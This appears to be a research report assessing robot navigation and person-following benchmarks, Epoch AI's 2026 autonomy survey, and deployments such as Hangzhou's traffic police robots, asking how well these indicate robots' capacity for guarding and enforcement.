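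In buildings outside the training data, an agent called BEVBert succeeded in 21% of runs. *HCSG* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that succeeded in 24%. When it detects people, it pauses to watch them, forecasts where they will go, and uses a vision-language model to describe what they are doing. It hit people in fewer runs than BEVBert, with a collision rate of 0.36 against 0.55, but averaged slightly more collisions per run, at 5.0 against 4.7.

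These low scores leave much room to improve, but they depend heavily on how the simulator checks for contact. Dong and colleagues lengthened BEVBert's steps from 25 centimetres to a metre and checked for collisions only at the end of each step. The collision rate fell from 0.55 to 0.26 and success rose to 26%, because the robot could in effect jump past people between checks. When they checked every 25 centimetres along the same long steps, success dropped to 0.4%.

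The older tests without people, from which HA-VLN grew, have a similar problem with walls and furniture. Many of them let a robot that hits a wall slide along it and keep going. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham, Luong and Le (2026) ran six published agents under this rule and found that they touched their surroundings in 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs. When a collision stopped the robot instead, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points.

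Much of that weakness is easy to fix. Pham and colleagues wrote an add-on that uses depth images and the robot's recent movements to block forward steps likely to hit something. It raised success by 7 to 29 points in the stricter setting for the five agents tested, without retraining them.

### Crossing a room without hitting anybody

Social navigation means reaching a destination while respecting the norms and etiquette of the people nearby. In *From Cognition to Precognition*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced a test of it called Social-HM3D. They found earlier tests unrealistic, citing published guidelines on evaluating social navigation, so they built theirs with Habitat 3.0, a simulator with animated people.

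The robot must reach a given goal position using depth images and its own location. The number of people in each of the 844 indoor scenes increases with the scene's size, up to six. Each person has two destinations, walks at 0.8 to 1.2 times the robot's speed, rests now and then, and steers around the other people.

Besides the success rate, the benchmark uses success weighted by path length, or SPL, a standard measure in navigation research:

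$$\text{SPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S_i \,\frac{\ell_i}{\max(p_i, \ell_i)}$$

$S_i$ is 1 if run $i$ succeeds and 0 otherwise, $\ell_i$ is the length of the shortest route, and $p_i$ is the distance the robot travelled. If the shortest route is 20 metres and the robot gets there in 25, the run scores 0.8. Two other scores are the human collision rate, which is the share of runs in which the robot hits somebody, and personal space compliance, which is the share of the time it stays at least a metre away from everyone.

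Gong and colleagues' own policy, Falcon, succeeded 55.2% of the time. *NavThinker* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports the best result of that year, a 59.5% success rate, for a policy that predicts how the scene will change after each movement it could make. Its SPL was 55.0%, so its successful routes were only slightly longer than the shortest ones. It also hit somebody in 39.1% of runs. Successes and collisions together make up almost 99% of runs, which suggests that nearly every failure was a collision with a person.

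The personal space score is a poor measure of this. Gong and colleagues also tested A\*, a classic route planner that picks a path at the start and doesn't adapt it to people. It hit somebody in 53.5% of runs, against 43.0% for Falcon, yet its personal space compliance was 90.6%, slightly better than Falcon's 89.6%. This is probably because there were so few people that even a robot that ignored them spent most of its time far from all of them.

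The 2026 improvement also looks fragile. The order reversed on Social-MP3D, a companion set of buildings that neither policy had trained on, where Falcon succeeded 51.7% of the time and NavThinker 47.3%. Hu and colleagues then put several robots in the same Social-HM3D scenes, each with its own goal. NavThinker's success rate fell to 30.0%, still the best of the five methods. The robots had no way to communicate, whereas a force of patrol robots would at least need to share information.

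Some of the rules make the task harder than a guard's. *Learning to Navigate Socially Through Proactive Risk Perception* (2025) describes a contest based on Social-HM3D that forbids maps of the whole building and any outside source of people's positions. A building's owner can give its guards a floor plan and camera feeds, but it is unclear how much this would help. Gong and colleagues gave one rule-based planner the exact position and speed of everybody in the scene, and it succeeded only 38.9% of the time, partly because it ran into furniture and walls while dodging people.

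### Keeping a described person in view

A person-following robot has to pick out somebody from a description, stay close enough to see them, and avoid running into them. *TrackVLA* (2025) introduced a policy for this and a benchmark, EVT-Bench, which has 804 simulated scenes and 100 different human figures.

*Motion Conditioned World Modeling for Embodied Visual Tracking* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark's three groups of 1,405 test runs each. The easiest has a single target to follow. Another adds other people, so the robot must use the description of the target to find the right one. In the "ambiguity" group, the people look alike. According to *TrackVLA++* (2025), the benchmark includes identical-looking figures and instructions that could fit more than one of them.

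A run succeeds if it ends with the robot facing the person it is following, from one to three metres away. The tracking rate is the share of time steps in which the robot is following that person successfully, so a robot can score well on it and still lose the person at the end. The collision rate here counts only runs that end because the robot hit that person.

The table gives success rates as Zhang and colleagues collected them in November 2026. VLingNav is another 2026 policy in their comparison.

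| Policy | Single target | Other people present | Ambiguous targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackVLA | 85.1% | 57.6% | 50.2% |
| TrackVLA++ | 86.0% | 66.5% | 51.2% |
| VLingNav | 88.4% | 67.6% | not given |
| Zhang and colleagues | 87.9% | 41.2% | 55.4% |

Following one person with nobody else around is close to solved in simulation. On an older test, Gym-UnrealCV, several policies keep the target in view for the full 500 steps in every run. Policies are improving more slowly at telling people apart, and the best ambiguity score rose only about five points in a year and a half. The ambiguity column is now the most useful of the three as an early warning, because its scores still have room to rise and a crowded street contains many people in similar coats.

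The published numbers are also somewhat uncertain. An open-source version of TrackVLA reportedly succeeded 64.8% of the time with a single target, but Zhang and colleagues got 47.2% when they reproduced the experiment. That gap is much larger than the differences between the leading policies.

Cost is unlikely to hold this skill back. Zhang and colleagues built their policy on a language model with half a billion parameters, about a fourteenth the size of the models behind TrackVLA and VLingNav. They trained it in around five hours on two consumer graphics cards.

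### Trials among real people

Dong and colleagues ran the most useful comparison between simulated scores and real behaviour. They trained two versions each of two agents, HA-VLN-CMA and HA-VLN-VL, one in simulated buildings without people and one in simulated buildings with people. They then tested all four versions on a Unitree Go2, a dog-sized four-legged robot, in real offices, living rooms, hallways and lobbies that were either empty or had two to four volunteers walking about freely.

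| Agent | Training | Simulation, with people | Real rooms, with people | Real rooms, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-VLN-CMA | without people | 3% | 9% | 26% |
| HA-VLN-VL | without people | 6% | 12% | 40% |
| HA-VLN-CMA | with people | 7% | 15% | 25% |
| HA-VLN-VL | with people | 14% | 18% | 44% |

When volunteers were present, success rates fell by more than half for three versions and by two fifths for the fourth. The simulation with people ranked the four versions in the same order as the real trials with people, but its success rates were 4 to 8 percentage points too low. The real trials in empty rooms gave a different order. HA-VLN-CMA trained with people came last in them, although it came second in the real trials with people. On this evidence, the simulation with people predicted behaviour among real people better than trials in an empty building did.

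The evidence is thin, however. As with RoboLab's comparison, four systems are too few to rule out a match by chance, and the gap between 25% and 26% in the empty rooms is too small to be meaningful. The simulated and real routes also differed. The failures are still informative. In one, a volunteer got up from a table and the robot walked into them. If people can defeat these robots by standing up, doing so deliberately would take little effort.

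Xu and colleagues tested their system on a wheeled robot in five situations, ten times each. In one, the robot had to approach two people who were talking and stop in front of them. Their system succeeded nine times and BEVBert three. Their system also beat BEVBert in simulation, but it succeeded only 24% of the time there, probably because a long route is harder than a short staged encounter. For person-following, Zhang and colleagues show a robot dog tracking people outdoors after training only in simulation. They give no success rate for the outdoor tests, so these can't be compared with the simulated score.

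Recordings are a cheaper way to include real people. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) used three general-purpose vision-language models to classify each moment in 25 recordings of robots driving indoors and through outdoor crowds as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen's judgements were best overall, but InternVL was better at warning early in several of the set-ups. A guard needs both abilities, and a high score for recognising danger doesn't guarantee a timely warning. Like HA-VLN's animated people, recorded people can't react to anything a new robot does.

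### People who do not make way

Nobody in these benchmarks deliberately blocks the robot, pushes past it or tries to get away from it. The people in HA-VLN ignore the robot, and those in Social-HM3D walk to their own destinations. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their Social-HM3D test leaves out behaviour such as yielding. EVT-Bench makes following harder by adding lookalikes and vague descriptions, but its targets don't object to being followed.

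The measures above can score a robot lower for guarding a doorway than for giving way. In a hypothetical case, a robot has orders to stay in a doorway for one minute. After 15 seconds a visitor comes up, stands half a metre away for the remaining 45, and bumps into it once. The robot doesn't move, and the visitor doesn't get in. Its personal space compliance is 25%, and it has had a collision with a person, which is enough to fail the run in HA-VLN. A robot that backed away as the visitor approached would let the visitor in, but it could score close to 100% on personal space with no collisions.

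Training can build in the same preference. To train Falcon, Gong and colleagues subtracted points whenever the robot came within two metres of somebody or was about to cross a person's predicted path. Neither penalty applied near the goal, so the robot could still finish beside people. Keeping its distance is sensible in a hospital corridor, but it also means that anybody who keeps walking towards such a robot can probably make it move away.

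The conflict is only partial. Even a strict guard lets tenants and cleaners through most of the time, and the skill is knowing whom to stop. HA-VLN covers some of this, since its instructions can require the robot to approach particular people as well as avoid them. But none of the scores measures whether a robot can tell when to refuse to give way.

Several of the underlying skills don't depend on politeness. Keeping to a route, avoiding furniture, noticing people and telling them apart are useful to a guard whether or not anybody cooperates. Forecasting where people will walk is probably another such skill. Gong and colleagues found that training a basic policy to forecast people's paths raised its success rate from 40.9% to 54.0%. Adding only the penalties raised it to 51.2%, and everything together raised it to 55.2%. The robot could therefore get most of the improvement from forecasting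 alone, without any training to be considerate.

However, forecasts may fail when people stop behaving as they did in training. NavThinker learns how a scene changes after each of the robot's movements, but it can only learn reactions that the simulated people have. If nobody in the simulation ever feints, doubles back or waits for the robot to turn away, the policy has no examples to help it predict those behaviors.

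The scores could therefore mislead a forecaster in either direction. They overstate what a robot could do against people who resist, because nobody in the tests resists. They may understate its usefulness to a ruler who doesn't care about injuries. A hospital would reject a robot that hit somebody in 39% of its runs, but a ruler who wanted to frighten people off a square might accept it, so a low score is weak evidence that such a ruler couldn't use the robot.

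Zhang and colleagues mention CoMaTrack, a 2026 project that trains person-following policies against adaptive opponents to make them more robust to interference, but don't include it in their results tables. Success rates against such opponents would be better evidence of enforcement capability than another few points on the single-target test, where the best policies already succeed nearly nine times in ten.

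## Epoch AI's 2026 survey of what robots can do reliably

Rivière and Denain (2026) surveyed which jobs robots can do well enough to be useful, rather than how robots score on benchmark tests. They published the survey, *Where Autonomy Works*, in February 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI.

Epoch AI chose 14 concrete tasks and looked for the robot that does each one best, whether an arm, a humanoid or a drone. It counted only robots that act without human control, which ruled out most factory robots because they follow scripts. It judged each task on reliability, speed compared with a person, cost, and transfer to new places and objects, then placed it in one of five stages.

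| Stage | Meaning | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC, inserting keys and other small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Robots have most of the skills and are fairly reliable in controlled settings | Sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
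| Pilot deployment | Robots do the real job in a few places or under tight limits | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially, safely and well enough to pay | Picking and placing varied warehouse goods, moving underwater |

All three navigation tasks (carrying a person, delivering food and moving underwater) have reached real use, but of the 11 object-handling tasks, only warehouse picking has. Policies already scored above 97% on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, by the time of the survey, so a near-perfect score in simulation is weak evidence that a robot is ready for real work.

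### Why navigation is ahead

Small errors matter less in navigation than in manipulation. A robot can cross a room while 10 centimetres off course, an error that would make it miss a glass it was trying to pick up. Rivière and Denain add that a robot that only moves has no contact forces to manage, and that navigation skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably than manipulation skills.

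The task closest to patrolling is taking a person to a destination in a large multi-storey building, using lifts and opening doors. No single robot does all of this. Self-driving wheelchairs carry passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, possibly on fixed routes, and Aethon's delivery carts navigate hospitals on their own at under 3 km/h. Robots have opened doors only in research settings, and those that use a lift by themselves take at least five times as long as a person. Most of these machines stay in one mapped building, and there is little evidence of how well they would work in another. That matters less for guarding a palace than for sending robots into an unfamiliar apartment block.

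Outdoors, wheeled robots deliver restaurant meals in parts of Japan at about 7 km/h. They cover small zones and occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of the road. Some four-legged robots reach 15 km/h, faster than most people jog. Some robots can also operate in rough country. Thousands of driverless trucks work in remote mines, and the Chinese company Unitree showed a humanoid walking for several hours in snow at −47°C.

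Battery life is a tighter limit. The best four-legged robots last about two hours on a charge. Wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and broken ground. A guard company needs at least two robot dogs to keep one on patrol all night, because one has to charge while the other walks.

Robots can handle objects profitably where the owner can arrange the surroundings to suit them. Amazon's Vulcan arm moves goods in and out of storage shelves at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time, possibly 99.9%. Amazon's own data show a lower rate. In *Stow*, Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) had observers label 100,000 attempts by a robot to fit goods into crowded fabric shelves. The robot succeeded in 85.9% of attempts. In 9.3% it kept hold of the item, which could go back for a later attempt, and in 4.8%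 something fell, broke or otherwise needed putting right. Reliability figures are hard to interpret without a definition of failure, and the roboticists may have counted only failures that stop the line. They may also have had easier picks in mind, or the robot may have improved since.

The handling task most relevant to guarding is probably using a key. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a lockbox and a door, taking about five times as long as a person, but the company did not show it opening any other lock. Its robots succeeded about 52% of the time across the set of challenges that included the key task.

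### Results since February

In the survey, a humanoid from the company Figure sorted packages for an hour with about 95% accuracy, at a quarter of human speed. In May 2026 Figure livestreamed three newer humanoids doing similar work in shifts. OODA Loop reported that they sorted 88,000 packages in roughly 72 hours with no remote operators. According to Noqta (2026), the company counted about 249,560 packages after 200 hours, sorted at near human speed. The roboticist Ayanna Howard was impressed by the endurance but said the machines still looked like a "science project". According to Humanoid.guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*, she pointed to barcodes facing the wrong way and a package knocked off the belt.

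Sorting is now close to the pilot stage, but it has been shown on a company's livestream rather than in a customer's warehouse. If the trials succeed, the logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

Household robots have improved at transfer, which Rivière and Denain call the main bottleneck. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes Figure's September results from 30 homes that the robots had never seen. The robots finished 56% of whole jobs, such as making a bed or tidying a living room, compared with 9% for a version trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour. That is a large gain, but a household robot that fails at nearly half its jobs is not ready for sale, so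 the assessment of tidying and laundry does not change.

None of these results clearly moves a task to another stage, but they suggest caution about predicting which tasks will stay hard. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of the challenge with the key says he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with cameras and simple grippers. He had expected the task to require a sense of force, but more demonstrations were enough.

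### The parts of guarding on the same scale

The table below applies Rivière and Denain's stages to the seven parts of a guard's job. They did not rate guarding, so the placements are this report's, and some are debatable.

| Part of guarding | Stage | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping to a route | Pilot deployment | Robots patrol real sites, often with people steering or supervising |
| Noticing people and anomalies | Pilot deployment | Software can pick out people, but humans mostly judge who belongs |
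| Following a person | Significant limits in lab | Robots follow people who walk normally and lose them among lookalikes |
| Getting people to obey | Early research | Robots can give spoken orders, but there is little sign that people obey them |
| Handling doors and barriers | Significant limits in lab | Robots have opened a few doors and locks, slowly |
| Physically stopping people | Early research | A heavy robot can block a doorway, but holding a person safely is unproven |
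| Working a whole shift | Pilot deployment | Robots have worked outdoors for months, with long interruptions |

The best evidence for the patrol rows comes from an equipment yard in San Bernardino, where California's transport department, Caltrans, wanted to stop thieves stripping parts from its vehicles. *Evaluation of Mobile Robot Teams for Security of Caltrans Equipment Yards* (Delshad Sisi and Linke, 2025) describes a six-month test of two robot dogs there in 2024. The vendor, Asylon, fitted the dogs with security cameras, and its pilots steered them from a remote operations centre, so they were not autonomous by the survey's definition.

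For about a third of the scheduled time, neither dog was on patrol, even excluding breakdowns and the first weeks. Pilots missed some patrols and called off others because of rain. Two power cuts each left one dog stranded in the yard and the other shut in its charging kennel, for 80 hours the first time and 56 the second. The yard had no confirmed thefts during the six-month trial, after four incidents of theft or vandalism in the preceding five months, but the trial was too short to show that the dogs prevented thefts. The dogs cost about $142,000 for the six months, while a human guard cost $110,000 a year.

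Delshad Sisi and Linke also staged a break-in. A yard worker opened toolboxes on a truck in front of one of the dogs, and its pilot followed him for ten minutes. Nobody called the police, because the man wore a badge and made no effort to hide, so the operators took him for an employee. He was in fact an employee, so this was a flawed test of their judgement. The researchers then told the operators to treat anyone in the yard after 8 p.m. as an intruder. Software could apply that rule without understanding how burglars behave. A curfew would simplify the job in the same way for robots patrolling a city.

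Rivière and Denain infer that some navigation robots are highly reliable because customers keep using them. This inference is weaker for guard robots, because the owner of a car park may never learn about a thief the robot missed, whereas restaurant staff soon hear about a meal that never arrived. Dublin, Ohio, ran a patrol robot that led to no arrests, and Fox News' *Cyber expert says 'Robo-Cops' are a reality that 'could' happen* reports that the city collected no other measure of the robot's performance.

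Many customers have stopped using security robots anyway. Reporters traced 21 deployments since 2015 and found that at least 13 had ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. A robot being tested at San Antonio's airport had difficulty scanning badges, navigating and responding to door alarms. In Tempe, Arizona, an onlooker outwitted a robot that had ordered him to leave, and a comedy show aired his video of it. Knightscope, the company with the most contracts in the count, has since bought a company that employs human guards. Some demand remains, though. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) reports a new contract for Asylon, the vendor in the Caltrans trial.

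### From a success rate to a working shift

Success rates multiply across the steps of one incident just as they do across the seven parts of guarding. With ten independent steps, from spotting an open gate to shutting it and reporting back, and 95% success at each, a robot completes the whole incident with probability

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

To complete 95% of incidents, it would have to succeed at each step about 99.5% of the time.

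The number of encounters matters as much as the number of steps. A robot at the entrance of an office block might deal with 200 people in a shift. If its success rate per encounter is $p$, it fails $200(1-p)$ times per shift on average, and the chance of a shift with no failures is $p^{200}$.

| Success per encounter | Average failures per shift | Chance of a shift without failure |
|---|---|---|
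| 95% | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

Warehouse-grade reliability of 99% therefore means about two failures every shift. How much that matters depends on what goes wrong. Rivière and Denain describe a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention. Its success rate was 99.4%, which implies about five bad folds. Two failures by a robot guarding an entrance could mean an injured visitor and an intruder inside the building.

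The average is the same whether or not failures are independent, but the chance of a shift without failures depends on independence, and real failures often happen together. In December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo ran about 1,000 driverless taxis. The cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day, but they sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and some of the delays added to the traffic jams. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that the cars also got in one another's way. Philip Koopman, a self-driving car safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management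 failure" and not a fault in the cars' software.

### Calling a human

A warehouse can tolerate a 1% failure rate because the robot can hand difficult cases to a person. Vulcan, for example, calls a worker when it can't handle an item. The item can wait, the worker is willing to come, and the company loses a little time. But the robot still has to detect that it has failed. Hudson and colleagues found that their robot often dropped things because it hadn't sensed that an item wasn't going in properly.

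If a power cut made 1,000 patrol robots ask for help at once, and 70 helpers each needed a minute per request, the last robot would wait about 14 minutes. During that time, an intruder might be able to walk past a robot guarding a door. The San Francisco power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A crowd could deliberately cut robots off from their helpers by jamming their radio links.

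The helpers can also refuse to cooperate, but a ruler may not need many of them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, which provide over 400,000 rides a week. Covering 70 posts around the clock takes roughly 300 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting those who clean, charge and repair the cars. A ruler could vet that many people for loyalty, and they wouldn't have to be citizens. Some of Waymo's assistants work abroad, and a foreign contractor may have less sympathy for a crowd on a screen than a local officer has for neighbours in the street.

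Waymo's ratio is probably too favourable for guarding, since other drivers mostly follow the rules and rarely try to defeat the cars. Robots facing a hostile crowd would need help much more often, and at a time when the helpers are most likely to doubt their orders. The number of requests per robot, on quiet days and in emergencies, would therefore be a useful early sign of how far a ruler could reduce the human force. Companies publish little data of this kind. In the United States, an investigation by Senator Markey's office (2026) found a "stunning lack of transparency" about how driverless-car companies use their remote operators.

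## Hangzhou's traffic police robots: what they do and what stays with officers

On 1 May 2026, police in the eastern Chinese city of Hangzhou put 15 robots on traffic duty around West Lake, in the shopping districts and on main roads. Each robot wears a black police cap, signals with two arms and moves on four wheels. The robots do a few parts of a guard's job every day among the public, so they are a useful check on whether benchmarks would have predicted such a deployment.

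### Warnings, gestures and directions

SUPCON Information, a local company, builds the robot and calls it the T2. It is 1.88 metres tall and weighs 98 kg. According to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report, the robot uses cameras, radar and an onboard computer to spot e-bike riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles over the stop line and pedestrians crossing against the lights. It then speaks to the offender. In People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026), a robot tells "the gentleman in black" that he has passed the stop line and should reverse, and the rider moves back at once. Mentioning clothes lets the robot address one person in a crowd without knowing who he is.

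If somebody ignores three reminders, the robot records the violation and sends it to a warning centre run by the traffic police, as *全国首支机器人交警中队,正式上岗* (徐, 2026) reported at the launch. *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (Popa, 2026) adds that a human at the centre decides what happens next. The robot has no power to fine, stop or arrest anybody.

The robot also directs traffic. It has eight stored gestures, such as "stop" and "turn left", and a link to the traffic lights keeps its arm movements in time with the signals. Passers-by can press a button to ask the way, and a large language model handles the conversation. According to *Robot traffic police deployed in Hangzhou* (2026), on the city's English website, the robots mostly guide pedestrians and tourists near the lake and the zoo, and concentrate on e-bikes at big junctions.

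None of these accounts describes a vision-language-action model, or any other robot foundation model, controlling the T2. Image recognition finds the violations, a language model talks to tourists, and the arms replay known movements. Hangxing No. 1, a single robot that began work in December 2025, learned its signals from the movements of real officers, according to *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* (2025), but a fixed set of signals is much easier to learn than handling a door.

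### What the published numbers support

Cao Hui, who heads SUPCON's centre for unmanned systems, told Reuters in August that the robots work from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. and move between preset positions without remote control. The police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. The robots' autonomy was narrow. Until an upgrade in September, each robot mostly faced one way and missed what happened on the other sides of the junction (骆 and 李, 2026, *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能*). The upgraded robots can turn to face any side, plan a route around the junction, stop for obstacles and wait for the lights before they cross. The police hoped to work up gradually to continuous patrols in all weather.

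The reported totals are hard to interpret because the period they cover is unclear. In late June, People's Daily Online reported 647.7 hours of service and more than 25,000 warnings since the launch. Fifteen robots working almost nine hours a day would reach that many hours in five days, so the totals probably cover only the May Day holiday. If they cover all eight weeks, the robots were off duty most of the time.

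By mid-September the total had reached 230,000 warnings, and 骆 and 李 report an average working day of more than nine hours. That works out to about 12 warnings per robot per hour, compared with about 39 in the June figures. Riders may have started breaking fewer rules, which would be a success. The holiday crowds may also have been unusually unruly, or the robots may have failed often and spent many days under repair. A running total of warnings isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

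SUPCON also says the robots helped to cut monthly cases of helmetless riding and stopping over the line by more than 40%. Reuters could not verify the company's figures, and the police did not respond to its questions. If the drop is real, it would be some of the best evidence so far that people obey robots. But showing that the robots caused it would require comparing these junctions with similar ones that have no robots. Riders also know that police officers back up the warnings, sometimes from just across the road. When People's Daily visited, the deputy head of the local traffic squadron was directing traffic on the other side of the same junction.

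The company says its violation detection is over 95% accurate, but the share of warnings that are mistaken depends on what that figure measures. Suppose the robot judges 95% of riders correctly, whether or not they are breaking a rule, and 50 of every 1,000 riders are. It would warn about 48 of the offenders and about 48 of the other 950 riders, so half its warnings would be mistaken. If behaviour then improved until only 10 riders in 1,000 broke the rule, more than four fifths of the warnings would be mistaken. If the figure instead means that 95% of warnings are correct, the problem is much smaller. A mistaken reminder to wear a helmet does little harm, but most cities would not tolerate a robot that detained people at the same error rate.

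The police say the robots have reduced the workload at key junctions by 30 to 50% at peak hours, but have not explained how they measured this. Wang Yinghui, a deputy squad leader, said the time saved lets front-line officers drink water and concentrate on emergencies and helping the public. The officers she describes are still at the junction. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* (2026) describes a robot in another Chinese city that directs traffic and warns offenders with no police on site. If that arrangement lasts, it is stronger evidence that a robot can replace an officer's labour, although it too depends on drivers cooperating.

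### Hangxing No. 2 at the marathon

Six months after the launch, on 1 November 2026, a robot with legs called Hangxing No. 2 joined the traffic police at the Hangzhou Marathon, which had 36,000 runners. It is a version of the DR02, a humanoid from the Hangzhou company DEEP Robotics. According to the company's description in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026), the robot is 1.78 metres tall, withstands heavy rain and works at temperatures from −20°C to 55°C. The company says it can also patrol preset routes, move between guard posts, cover the blind spots of fixed cameras, and detect pedestrians crossing and vehicles cutting in.

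Much less is known about what it did on the day. *从42.195公里读懂杭州这座城* (徐 and 朱, 2026) describes the robot in half a sentence, moving slowly through the crowd before the start and guiding people. That suggests it could walk among a dense but friendly crowd without causing trouble, at least for a while. Neither account reports how far it walked, how many warnings it gave, or whether somebody was steering it.

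A trial a month earlier, during the National Day holiday, is more informative about the same model. The newspaper article *“你已越线，请退后”西湖景区来了人形机器人* (王, 2026) describes a junction near West Lake where officers were already managing three crossings when the reporter arrived at 9 a.m. Half an hour later, staff from DEEP Robotics brought two large boxes and spent another half hour setting up a robot. An employee then steered it across the road and back. It stepped down from the kerb steadily, to the relief of a bystander who had expected it to fall. The employee told the reporter that the robot could navigate and avoid obstacles by itself.

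He may have been right, since a company might steer a new robot through its first crossing as a precaution. But the reporter saw the robot being controlled remotely and was only told about its autonomy. The reporter did see it stand in the cycle lane, respond to the lights, remind riders about helmets and ask people over the line to step back. It also clapped and made a heart sign for a girl who asked it to.

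The company chose the holiday partly because it rained throughout, and it wanted to test whether the DR02 could keep working in the rain. 杭州网's *最萌“打工人”执勤！国庆西湖边偶遇机器人“交警”* (2026) reports that the trial confirmed that it could, but doesn't give the robot's working hours or report whether it broke down. The robot's reflective vest had "test" printed on the chest.

### Singapore, the US border and New York

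Singapore plans to give its robots much harder work. Its Home Team, which includes the police, the prison service and the civil defence force, opened a Humanoid Robotics Centre on 30 September 2026 with about S$100 million in funding. Robots are due to work alongside officers in real operations by 2028 (Sun, 2026, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*). The proposed jobs include containing chemical leaks, investigating the scene after an explosion, checking prison yards and searching cells. The centre has a mock cell, parts of a mock chemical plant and equipment for recording human demonstrations. An earlier headline in the same newspaper gave mid-2027 as the deadline for the rollout, so the schedule may already have slipped.

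Edwin Tong, the minister at the opening, said the aim was to support officers, not replace them. Most of the list fits that aim because it is about keeping people away from danger. Searching a cell is different because it is part of how the state controls prisoners. To do it alone, a robot would need to handle bedding, drawers and small objects, and cope with a prisoner who didn't want it to find anything.

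The evidence for American interest is thinner. *Department of Homeland Security Seeking Humanoid Robots to Patrol Southern Border* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a Fox News report that department officials attended at least one presentation by Foundation, which makes humanoids for military use. Its founder, Sankaet Pathak, suggests that the robots could fill the gaps between watchtowers and drones. The department and Foundation have not signed a contract. The presentation shows that officials are willing to listen, but they may listen to many companies whose products don't work yet.

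A police robot project in New York ended within months. In September 2023 the city's police began testing a Knightscope K5, a wheeled security robot with cameras, on night shifts in the Times Square subway station. Mayor Eric Adams promoted it as costing about $9 an hour, but officers accompanied it on its rounds, so their wages added to the cost. The robot also couldn't climb stairs. The city had withdrawn it by February 2024.

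### Deployment without benchmark gains

The table compares how the five systems work. For the first two and New York's K5, "none reported" means that only more ordinary methods appear in public descriptions.

| System | How it moves | What it detects or is meant to do | Robot foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou's T2 | Preset positions and stored gestures, with route planning since September 2026 | Traffic violations, requests for directions | None reported |
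| Hangxing No. 2 | Walks preset routes and makes standard gestures | Traffic violations, public enquiries | None reported |
| Singapore's humanoids | In development, using human demonstrations and simulation | Hazardous work, cell searches, yard checks | Planned |
| Foundation's border proposal | Walks on two legs | Watching gaps between towers and drones | Unknown |
| New York's K5 | Wheeled patrol with an escort | Recording video, calling for help | None reported |

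Hangzhou deployed its traffic police robots without waiting for success on embodied benchmarks. According to People's Daily Online, development began in June 2025, when a team studied 28 junctions and collected over 1,200 hours of traffic data. The robots went through four major upgrades and helped at two half marathons before the launch in May. Huang Wei, who heads the traffic police's technology unit, said that every step of the September upgrade came from feedback gathered on the street (王 and 李, 2026, *“杭警智行”交管机器人升级版上岗*).

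Anyone relying on tests of how well robots move among people would probably not have expected this deployment. On Social-HM3D, which simulates crossing busy rooms, even the best robot of 2026 often hit somebody. The designers in Hangzhou made the job easier. Their robot stands at a chosen spot, stops when something is in its way and lets people walk round it, so it doesn't need to predict where everybody will go. Gains in opening drawers or sorting fruit were irrelevant, because the T2's arms only signal.

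Progress in image recognition and language models probably mattered. The robots have to spot a rider without a helmet among dozens of others and understand tourists' unclear questions. The September upgrade added a language model specialised for traffic. Scores on tests of those skills might have predicted the launch better than any embodied benchmark.

The robots in Hangzhou don't have enforcement capability, since they can't keep an unwilling person out of anywhere. It would therefore be unfair to say that the embodied benchmarks failed to warn of that capability before the launch. The case does give reason to doubt that putting robots on police duty means machines can do police work, or that low benchmark scores mean police will keep robots off the street.

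Singapore will provide a better test because searching cells and handling chemical spills require the skills that handling benchmarks measure. If handling scores keep rising and the robots search real cells without teleoperation in 2028, that would support using the scores as a leading indicator. The link would look weak if the scores rise but the robots are used that year only to fetch supplies for ambulances, another possible job for them.

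### Why officers keep the power to stop people

Making an arrest would be technically difficult for a robot. None of the accounts describes the T2 taking hold of anybody, and a robot designed to roll between fixed spots is unlikely to catch a rider on an e-bike. Other robots are getting stronger. Zhang mentions Unitree's new H2-X humanoid, which the company says could shield a person from an attack or lift the front of a car. But whole-body strength and balance aren't enough for a robot to restrain a struggling person without hurting them.

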